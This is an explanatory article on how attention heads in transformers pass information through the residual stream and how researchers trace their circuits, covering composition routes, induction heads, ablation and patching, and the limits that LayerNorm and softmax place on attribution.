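# How attention heads communicate in transformers, and how their circuits are traced

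## How attention heads write to and read from a shared vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a prediction of the next token. Of its many small components, only the attention heads can move information from one token's position to another's. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from a trained network's numbers, what algorithm it runs. Much of that work involves tracing which preceding components supplied the information that led a late head to give most of its attention to one particular earlier word.

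Attention heads pass information to later heads only through a single vector per token. Every other component adds to that same vector, which makes it hard to trace what one head passes to another.

### The residual stream

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of a token embedding, which depends on what the token is, and a positional embedding, which depends on where the token is in the text. The vector then passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every head and MLP adds its own 768-entry vector to the running sum instead of overwriting it.

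Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running sum its usual name, the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a layer receives at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at that position. The equality is exact. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the sum into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

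"Writing" to the stream means adding a vector to it. "Reading" means multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights. A step called LayerNorm rescales the stream before each read, but the algebra below leaves it out. An MLP reads one token's vector at a time, so it cannot bring in information from other tokens. Each of its neurons measures the vector along one direction, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds a multiple of a second direction back to the stream.

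In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons in each layer and the 144 heads across all layers share a residual stream of 768 dimensions. What one component writes stays in the sum unless a later one writes its negative. The stream's individual coordinates mean nothing by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions and subspaces, and pay little attention to individual coordinates.

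### One head, step by step

The token a head writes to is the destination, $d$, and a token it reads from is a source, $s$. A source can be the destination itself or any earlier token, because a mask hides later ones. In GPT-2 small, the head does the following.

1. It multiplies the destination's vector by a 64 × 768 matrix to get a query of 64 numbers, $q_d = W_Q x_d$.
2. It multiplies each source's vector by another 64 × 768 matrix to get a key, $k_s = W_K x_s$.
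3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. This is the attention score of the pair.
4. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ and applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each number and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights $a_{ds}$, which are positive and sum to one. If there were two sources with scaled scores of 2 and 0, they would get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.
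5. It computes a value for each source, $v_s = W_V x_s$, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by a 768 × 64 matrix $W_O$. The head adds the result to the stream at the destination.

Textbooks usually describe the last step differently, as stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. This is equivalent to cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and summing the outputs. So the heads of a layer work independently, and each adds a separate term to the stream.

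The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$\text{score}(d,s) = (W_Q x_d)^\top (W_K x_s) = x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

and the same substitution for the output gives

$$\text{output}(d) = \sum_s a_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK matrix determines how strongly a destination attends to each source, and the OV matrix determines what the head carries over from a source it attends to. Queries and keys don't need to be studied separately because their individual entries are arbitrary. Rotating the 64-dimensional space they live in changes both but leaves the score the same. The multiplied-out matrices are meant for analysis, since running a model with them would be very slow.

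Vectors here are columns, and matrices multiply them from the left. Other conventions are common, so two papers can seem to disagree when only their notation differs. For example, Wang stores the query and key matrices transposed and so writes $W_Q W_K^\top$ for the same QK matrix.

Both products are 768 × 768, but they act through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so their rank (the number of independent directions on which they act) is at most 64. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions of a source's vector therefore have no effect on a given head's scores. This makes selective communication possible, because two heads can use the same stream without interacting if one writes only to directions the other does not read. The bottleneck may be tighter in practice. According to Wang, trained heads use all 64 dimensions to some degree, but often only a few of them strongly.

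### Breaking a matrix into single directions

The standard tool for seeing which directions a matrix uses is the singular value decomposition. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For a head's QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, note that the sum needs no more than 64 terms:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term has rank one. It measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_i$ (the singular value), and produces an output along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. For the OV matrix this is a list of what the head picks up and what it writes in return. For the QK matrix, which takes in a vector on either side, the decomposition turns the score into

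$$\text{score}(d,s) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot x_d)(v_i \cdot x_s).$$

A term contributes only if the destination's vector has a component along $u_i$ and the source's vector has one along the matching $v_i$.

None of this depends on the size of the model. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies the same decomposition to QK matrices in Llama-70B, and *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions ordered by strength, but whether any of them corresponds to something a person would recognise has to be shown case by case.

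### The problem of isolating one write

A stream with three dimensions is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that two earlier heads have written to the source token, head A the vector $(2,0,0)$ and head B the vector $(0,1,3)$, and that nothing else has. The source's vector is their sum, $(2,1,3)$. The destination's vector is $(1,0,1)$. The later head, the reader, has a QK matrix that responds only to the first coordinate on both sides:

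$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{score} = (1,0,1)\, W_{QK} \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix} = 2.$$

The score is a sum over the parts of the source's vector, so it can be separated into a contribution of 2 from A and 0 from B. B's write has a length of about 3.2, compared with 2 for A, so judging influence by the size of each head's write would wrongly favor B. Inspecting the vector $(2,1,3)$ would not reveal each head's influence either, because the sum doesn't show which head wrote what.

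If B writes $(-2,1,3)$ instead, A still contributes 2 but B contributes −2. The score is therefore 0, which makes it look as if the reader has received nothing.

Real heads are in the same situation on a larger scale. Researchers name heads by layer and index within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9. In GPT-2 small, the stream that head 9.9 reads contains the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine MLPs, plus the token and position embeddings. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) describes the task as separating the signals between heads from the residual background.

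### Circuits, ablation and patching

A write's contribution to a score also doesn't tell us what the model would do without that write. In the first version of the example, removing A's write lowers the score from 2 to 0, but the attention weights hardly change if every other source has a score far below zero. Finding out what the model would do requires an intervention, which means running the model, changing an internal value partway through, and letting the computation continue.

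Such experiments look for a circuit. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's graph of computations. Nodes are typically heads or MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to a particular input of another. The circuit for a behaviour is the part of the graph that carries it out. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, instead defines circuits over features, the properties of the input that the model represents internally, and admits that the term is fuzzy.

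Ablation removes a component's output to see how the model's behavior changes. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as if it were a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is the same in all of those prompts and drops whatever varies, so the choice of reference set determines what the experiment removes.

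Patching replaces an internal value with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved value copied in, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts share their language and grammar, so any shift comes from the landmark.

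Copying a component's value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a behaviour needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it because the other is still wrong. If either component is enough alone, corrupting only one doesn't break the behaviour, and restoring either one repairs it.

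Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. To test a single edge between two components, researchers have to change the value only in the input to the later component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formalizes this distinction.

### The usual task and the usual model

Researchers need a behaviour on which to measure an intervention's effect. The most common choice in this literature is the indirect object task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model gets a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, using single-token names, places and objects so that the answer is one token and positions line up across sentences.

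The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The logit difference suits the residual stream well because, apart from the final LayerNorm, each component's write adds its own amount to it. This is because the difference is the dot product of the last stream vector with one fixed direction. Probabilities are not additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also ignores anything that only makes names in general more likely, since that raises both logits together. However, it can improve just because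 the wrong name's logit fell. In a corrupted run, where the wrong name has the higher logit, a patch that only damages the model will therefore push the difference in the right direction.

Accuracy figures for the task should be compared more carefully than they usually are. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only two names. Mueller and colleagues report 92% for GPT-2 small, but they use different prompts and have the model generate its most probable token, so the correct name must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

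GPT-2 small became the standard test model largely for practical reasons. Its weights are public, and with 124 million parameters it takes little compute to run thousands of times, so researchers can test all 144 heads one after another. As results accumulated, researchers could also check new methods against connections that earlier work had established, which is how Merullo and colleagues chose the heads they studied. Wang and colleagues compared such work to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species helps researchers understand others.

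*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names GPT-2 among the models in use that meet only some of the criteria for a good model organism. These criteria include a training process that others can repeat and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 is also a weak model. It scored 92% on the indirect object task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but no more than 10% on any of the arithmetic, multiple-choice and science questions. Mueller and colleagues warn that larger models may rely on different mechanisms.

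Even models with the same architecture can differ in how many heads they need to carry an answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that shared one training recipe and differed only in their random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the indirect object task. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when swapped in from another prompt, switch the model to that prompt's answer. At a strict threshold of 95% success, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. It therefore takes further experiments to show that a circuit traced in GPT-2 small holds for another trained network.

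## Three routes from one head to another: queries, keys and values

Each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head's output can reach a later head by three routes. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Substituting the earlier head's output into the later head's formulas shows what each route can do.

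### Putting the writer into the reader's formulas

Let $w_i$ be the vector that the writer added at position $i$, and $e_i$ everything else in the stream there, so that $x_i = e_i + w_i$. The reader's score then has four terms:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \underbrace{e_d^\top W_{QK}\, e_s}_{\text{no writer}} + \underbrace{w_d^\top W_{QK}\, e_s}_{\text{queries}} + \underbrace{e_d^\top W_{QK}\, w_s}_{\text{keys}} + \underbrace{w_d^\top W_{QK}\, w_s}_{\text{both}}$$

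The writer is also a head, so its output has the form given earlier, summed over the tokens $t$ that it read:

$$w_i = \sum_t a^{1}_{it}\, W^{1}_{OV}\, x_t$$

Superscript 1 marks the writer and superscript 2 marks the reader. Substituting this expression into the reader's score and output formulas gives one matrix product for each route.

| Route | Where the writer must write | Product of weights | What changes in the reader |
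|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | destination token | $(W^{2}_{QK})^\top W^{1}_{OV}$ | where it attends |
| K-composition | source token | $W^{2}_{QK}\, W^{1}_{OV}$ | where it attends |
| Queries and keys at once | both tokens | $(W^{1}_{OV})^\top W^{2}_{QK}\, W^{1}_{OV}$ | where it attends |
| V-composition | source token | $W^{2}_{OV}\, W^{1}_{OV}$ | what it moves |

If one of these products is zero, the writer cannot affect the reader by that route on any prompt. Composition scores measure how large the products are, to estimate from the weights alone how strongly two heads can interact.

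The term with the writer on both sides makes contributions hard to add up. Suppose this term is 4, the term with the writer on neither side is 1, and the other two are 0, for a score of 5. Removing the writer from the queries alone lowers the score by 4, and so does removing it from the keys alone. Removing it from both also lowers the score by 4, not 8. The two sides can also involve different writers. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads in earlier layers, which gives 132 terms for queries, 132 for keys, and 17,424 for pairs with one head on each side.

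### Virtual heads and the number of paths

Q- and K-composition change the reader's attention weights. V-composition leaves the weights alone and changes the content that the reader carries over. Its effect on the reader's output is

$$\sum_s a^{2}_{ds}\, W^{2}_{OV} \sum_t a^{1}_{st}\, W^{1}_{OV}\, x_t = \sum_t (A^{2}A^{1})_{dt}\; W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}\; x_t,$$

where $A$ is a head's table of attention weights, with one row per destination. The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head. It has one attention pattern, $A^2A^1$, and one OV matrix, $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggested that virtual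 heads may already do that work.

Virtual heads appear when one multiplies out the whole model, a technique called path expansion. For a two-layer model without MLPs, with the attention weights held fixed,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(1+\sum_{h_2} h_2\Big)\Big(1+\sum_{h_1} h_1\Big)W_E,$$

where $W_E$ is the token embedding, $W_U$ the unembedding, and each $h$ stands for one head's operation: average over the sources, then multiply by the OV matrix. The 1 stands for the stream passing the layer unchanged. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path from embedding to logits, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through two. That makes 169, or $13^2$. A model with 12 such layers has $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion.

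Most of these paths may contribute almost nothing. But Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models, because they suit tasks that need little information, such as passing on the tense of a text. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and at least 64 dimensions, which is a lot of capacity to use on a single fact like tense.

A one-layer model has only the direct path and the single-head paths. The direct path can only predict the next token from the current one. A single head adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. They found that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token ("in" or "at") affects how much the head attends to "keep"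 but not what the head copies from it.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Two layers can do something more general, such as continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "red fox saw red", with each word one token. A reasonable guess for the next token is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" last time.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
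| Token | red | fox | saw | red |
| Note from the previous-token head | none | previous token: red | previous token: fox | previous token: saw |
| Does the note match "red" at position 4? | no | yes | no | no |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. Its OV matrix writes the identity of that token into a part of the stream that the token's own embedding does not use. The vector for "fox" now also contains the information that "red" came before it.
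2. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query at position 4 from the token "red". Its keys come from the notes that the previous-token head wrote. The score is therefore highest for position 2.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "fox".

The two heads are connected through K-composition. The term $x_4^\top W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}\,x_1$ determines where the induction head attends. The head attends to position 2 because the tokens at positions 4 and 1 are the same. A head in the first layer could match "red" only against each source's own token, so it would attend to position 1 and copy "red" again.

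Q-composition can produce the same behaviour in a model that stores positions in the stream, as GPT-2 small does. A first-layer head attends from the second "red" to the first one and copies its position. The later head then uses the copied position to form a query for the next position. Elhage and colleagues' models add positional information only when they compute queries and keys, so their heads cannot copy it and cannot use this second algorithm.

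### What Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues trained attention-only models, typically with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. In one two-layer model, they measured the overlap between every first-layer head and the queries, keys and values of every second-layer head. Their first figure showed substantial composition only through keys, from a single head that mostly attended to the previous token. They later found a software bug that had hidden other connections. In the corrected figure, the connection from that head is just as strong, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

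They tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also looked at eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. If the matrix that takes attended tokens to logits has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own logits, as copying requires. They applied the same test to the K-composition term to see whether it favours matching tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both tests. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

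To measure how much paths of different lengths matter, Elhage and colleagues ran the model several times. They saved every head's attention weights in the first run and reused them in all later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream instead, which leaves only the direct path. In each run after that, they added the outputs saved from the previous run and saved the new ones. Information can therefore pass through at most one head in the third run, at most two in the fourth, and so on. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next is the contribution of the added paths.

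"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that paths through two heads had a "pretty small marginal effect". Among single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most. The experiment held the attention weights fixed, so it measured only V-composition. An induction head counts as a single-head path here even though it depends on K-composition to choose its source, so the result doesn't mean that the two layers hardly interact.

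### Induction in larger and different models

Large models also form many induction heads, and Elhage and colleagues report that K-composition with a previous-token head is again the basic building block. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested the induction heads themselves in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In each model, Xu selected the few heads that attended most selectively to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Removing them damaged the model's ability to complete a repeated pair of random tokens much more than removing random heads from the same layers did. However, the intact models got only about 1% to 5% of these answers right, so accuracy could not fall far.

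In every model Wang tested, heads other than the five clearest induction heads supplied part of this ability. Ablating those five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that the models, which included GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, got from repetition. A circuit can also match more than one preceding token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two heads in the first layer and one in the second are enough to match the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$. An earlier construction needed three layers.

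The most important term in an attention score can be the one where earlier heads contribute to both the query and the key. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) studied masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and can attend to both earlier and later text. At a hidden position, the embedding encodes only that a token is missing, so an induction head has nothing to match unless an earlier head writes something there. In six attention-only models with two or three layers, first-layer heads wrote the identity of the left or right neighbour at both the hidden position and the position holding the answer. The term where such a head contributed to both the query and the key added 2.7 to 8.3 to the induction heads' scores, while every other term added less than 2.4.

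Heads can also use these routes in sequence. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a small encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the prompt and another writes the answer. A prompt might define A as red and B as blue, show by example how a function S reorders its two arguments, and end with "A S B" for the model to work out.

One head writes each symbol's place in the question onto that symbol's definition. A second head moves this information from the symbol to its colour word, which is an example of V-composition. The output head, which produces the answer, reads the information there through its keys. Separate heads supply the output head's query with the place that should come next. When Tang and colleagues swapped the place information of A and B on the key side, the output head's attention moved from red to blue, as they had predicted.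 The model's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, partly because two other heads do similar work.

### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text to do induction. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. To do this for $n$ tokens, a one-layer model with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision needs $h \times m \times p$ to be at least proportional to $n$. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision proportional to $\log n$.

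The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They write a sequence in which Bob puts a symbol before each of Alice's bits, using a question mark for the bit he wants and zeros for the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, and induction from that last token gives the bit Bob wants.

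In a single layer, each key and value depends on only one token, so each head's output is a ratio of sums that split into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice can summarise her part in a message whose length is proportional to $h \times m \times p$, and Bob can use it to work out the model's answer. But no message shorter than $k$ bits can always give Bob the bit he wants, so $h \times m \times p$ has to grow with $k$. The argument doesn't extend to a second layer, because a previous-token head in the first layer can add information about the preceding symbol to the vector of each of Alice's bits.

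The theorem describes growth, so it has little bearing on models of ordinary size. Catruna and Radoi also trained conventional next-token models with 16 heads, a width of 512 and texts of 512 tokens. Heads times width is 8,192 in these models, so the bound as stated would permit a one-layer solution. But the one-layer models stayed near zero on induction throughout training, while the two-layer models learned it, so training evidently fails to find a one-layer solution even where the theorem allows one.

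For harder tasks, no amount of extra width or precision can replace heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that a single attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot do $(k+1)$-hop induction, in which the model repeats the lookup $k+1$ times, each time starting from the token it has just found. They proved the same limit for parity, the task of deciding whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones. A layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$.

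Each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on one token. Putting $k$ such fractions over a common denominator gives products of $k$ terms, so every product leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits. Flipping the missing bit changes the right answer but not the product. If we add up the products over all inputs, counting products from inputs with odd parity as negative, the total is zero, which could not happen if the model were always right.

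### A task that two heads can do without communicating

For $k=1$, this result means that one head cannot tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but two heads can. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a solution by Viswanathan in which one head in effect computes AND and the other OR. Their outputs are added in the residual stream, and neither head reads the other's.

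Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a similar difference on a simplified indirect object task. Each prompt has a start marker, three names and an end marker, and the model must give the name that occurs only once. For "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and for "John Mary John" it is "Mary". The names come from a set of six, which gives 60 possible prompts. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or LayerNorm.

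A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. A model with two heads of half the size, and the same number of parameters, got every prompt right. Every training batch contained all 60 prompts, so this doesn't test whether the solution generalizes to new ones. The first head attended to the first two names, and its output lay closest to the sum of the correct and incorrect names' directions. The second head's output lay closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs in the residual stream roughly cancels the incorrect name.

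Adhikari also describes the second head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. This can be true only as an average over many prompts. In a one-layer model, the attention score of each source depends on that source's own token and position, so changing the third name from "Mary" to "John" can't change how the head divides its attention between the first two names. A simpler account that fits this limit is that one head raises the logits of both names, while the other attends mainly to the third name and lowers that name's logit.

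Adhikari trained a model with two layers and one head in each, and found that the second head depended on the first. To test each route, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. So this model relies mainly on Q- and V-composition, whereas the minimal induction circuit uses K-composition.

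The effects these percentages measure overlap, because removing the first head from either the queries or the keys also removes the term in which it enters both. A drop of 100% also leaves the model less accurate than random guessing among six names, which would be right about 17% of the time. So the subtraction must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

GPT-2 small solves the full indirect object task with a longer chain of heads across several layers. Adhikari suggests that a model trained on general text may need this more complicated circuit because the same heads have to serve many tasks. The experiments on small models don't settle this, because Adhikari used only one rigid sentence pattern and did not test longer or more varied prompts.

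## What is exactly linear and what is only treated as linear

The composition formulas left out LayerNorm, biases and MLPs. Several of the small models on which researchers checked the formulas also lack these parts, but GPT-2 small has them all. Whether researchers can still separate one head's contribution to another depends on which steps between the two heads are linear. A linear step applied to a sum of writes gives the same result as applying it to each write separately and adding the outputs, so each write has a definite share of the result.

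| Step | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding writes to the stream | exact | none |
| Turning two vectors into a score with the QK matrix | exact | linear in each vector while the other stays the same |
| Carrying values from sources to the destination | linear once frozen | the attention weights stay as they were |
| LayerNorm before each read | linear once frozen | each token's scale stays as it was |
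| Softmax, from scores to attention weights | not linear | a write's effect depends on the scores of all sources |
| MLPs between the two heads | not linear | a write's effect depends on what else reaches the same neuron |

Freezing a number means recording its value during the model's normal run and treating it as a constant. The shares then add up exactly to what the model computed on that prompt. But they may not match the effect of removing a writer and rerunning the model, because the frozen number would also change in a real rerun.

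Attention weights are sometimes treated as fixed, as in the comparison of path lengths by Elhage and colleagues. A component then gets credit for the content it supplied to a source position but not for raising that position's attention score. Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through learned features, originally froze all attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that for many prompts this left out the crux of the computation.

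### LayerNorm

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to a token's vector each time a layer reads it:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's 768 entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula subtracts the mean, divides by $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. Researchers can move every step except the division into the neighbouring weights without approximation, which they call folding.

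Franco and Crovella describe how TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, folds the linear steps of layer normalization into the model's weights and biases. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and then by $W_Q$ is the same as multiplying once by a version of $W_Q$ with rescaled columns. Adding $\beta$ before $W_Q$ is the same as adding the fixed vector $W_Q\beta$ afterwards, so $\beta$ becomes part of a bias. The library also adjusts every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that each write has a mean of zero. The sum of the writes then has a mean of zero too, so the mean no longer needs to be subtracted. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that never subtracts the mean.

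The division by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. Suppose that normalising means dividing by the vector's length, and that one head writes $(3,0)$ and another writes $(0,4)$. Their sum $(3,4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without the second write, the vector is $(3,0)$, which has length 3 and becomes $(1,0)$. Removing the second write therefore raises the first coordinate from 0.6 to 1, although the first head wrote the same vector both times. A later head that reads only the first coordinate is affected by the second head, even though the second head wrote nothing to that coordinate.

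Freezing the scale means dividing both writes by 5, so the first writer's share is $(0.6,0)$ and the second's is $(0,0.8)$. Franco and Crovella do the equivalent in GPT-2 small by multiplying each write by the scale factor measured at the reader's input for the token that received the write.

With everything else folded in and biases left aside, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \frac{x_d^\top W_{QK}\,x_s}{\sigma_d\,\sigma_s}.$$

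A write that changes $\sigma_d$ at the destination multiplies all of that destination's scores by the same factor, which makes the head's attention sharper or more spread out. A write that changes $\sigma_s$ at a source affects only that source's score.

The scale also makes writes hard to compare by size. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. A write of a given size therefore has roughly a tenth of the effect there. Elhage and colleagues add that paths through different layers are scaled differently, so their importance is not directly comparable either.

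### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the division from GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. Replacing $\sigma$ in every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair.

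The resulting models predict text almost as well as before. On held-out text of the kind used for the extra training, their loss (the average prediction error) was between 0.01 and 0.07 higher than that of models given the same extra training with LayerNorm intact. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), a variant that keeps only the final LayerNorm reached losses in the same range. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports removing all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-scale model with a loss increase of 0.0087. That model used sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero.

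A model can therefore learn to do without the division, but freezing the scale can still introduce error in a model that has it. Baroni and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 small by calculating each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in two ways. The first was direct logit attribution, which multiplies the head's write by the unembedding and freezes the scale of the final LayerNorm. The second subtracted the write from the last stream vector and recomputed the scale. Over 1,000 texts, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without LayerNorm the gap was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed.

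It is easy to work out where the error comes from. Let $r$ be the last stream vector, $c$ the head's write and $u$ the unembedding direction of the token, with $\sigma$ the scale before removing $c$ and $\sigma'$ the scale after. Then

$$\text{frozen estimate} - \text{true effect} = \big((r-c)\cdot u\big)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The error is what everything else in the residual stream contributes to the logit, multiplied by the relative change in scale. When a head's own effect is small, the error can easily be larger than that effect.

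The formula also shows why the 49% shouldn't be carried over to other measurements. That figure is for the logit of a single token. The logit difference on the indirect object task averages only 3.56, so if removing a head with little effect of its own changed the scale by 1%, the error would be about 0.04. The 49% was also measured at the final LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues did not measure the error at a head's input, which affects attention scores.

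Some neurons work mainly by changing the LayerNorm scale $\sigma$, so freezing it hides what they do. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount. An equal change to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the large vectors also increase $\sigma$, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of each of three such neurons with its average, the original model's loss rose, while the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change.

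They also tested attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching that multiplies the change in an internal value by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that value. On 480 indirect object prompts, the approximation was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, which researchers had often blamed for the method's errors. Softmax and the MLPs are therefore the likely causes.

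### Softmax and MLPs

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so each source's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If a head has two sources with scaled scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.98. Removing a signal that contributed 2 to its score lowers the weight to 0.88. If the scores had been 2 and 0, removing the same signal would have lowered the weight from 0.88 to 0.50.

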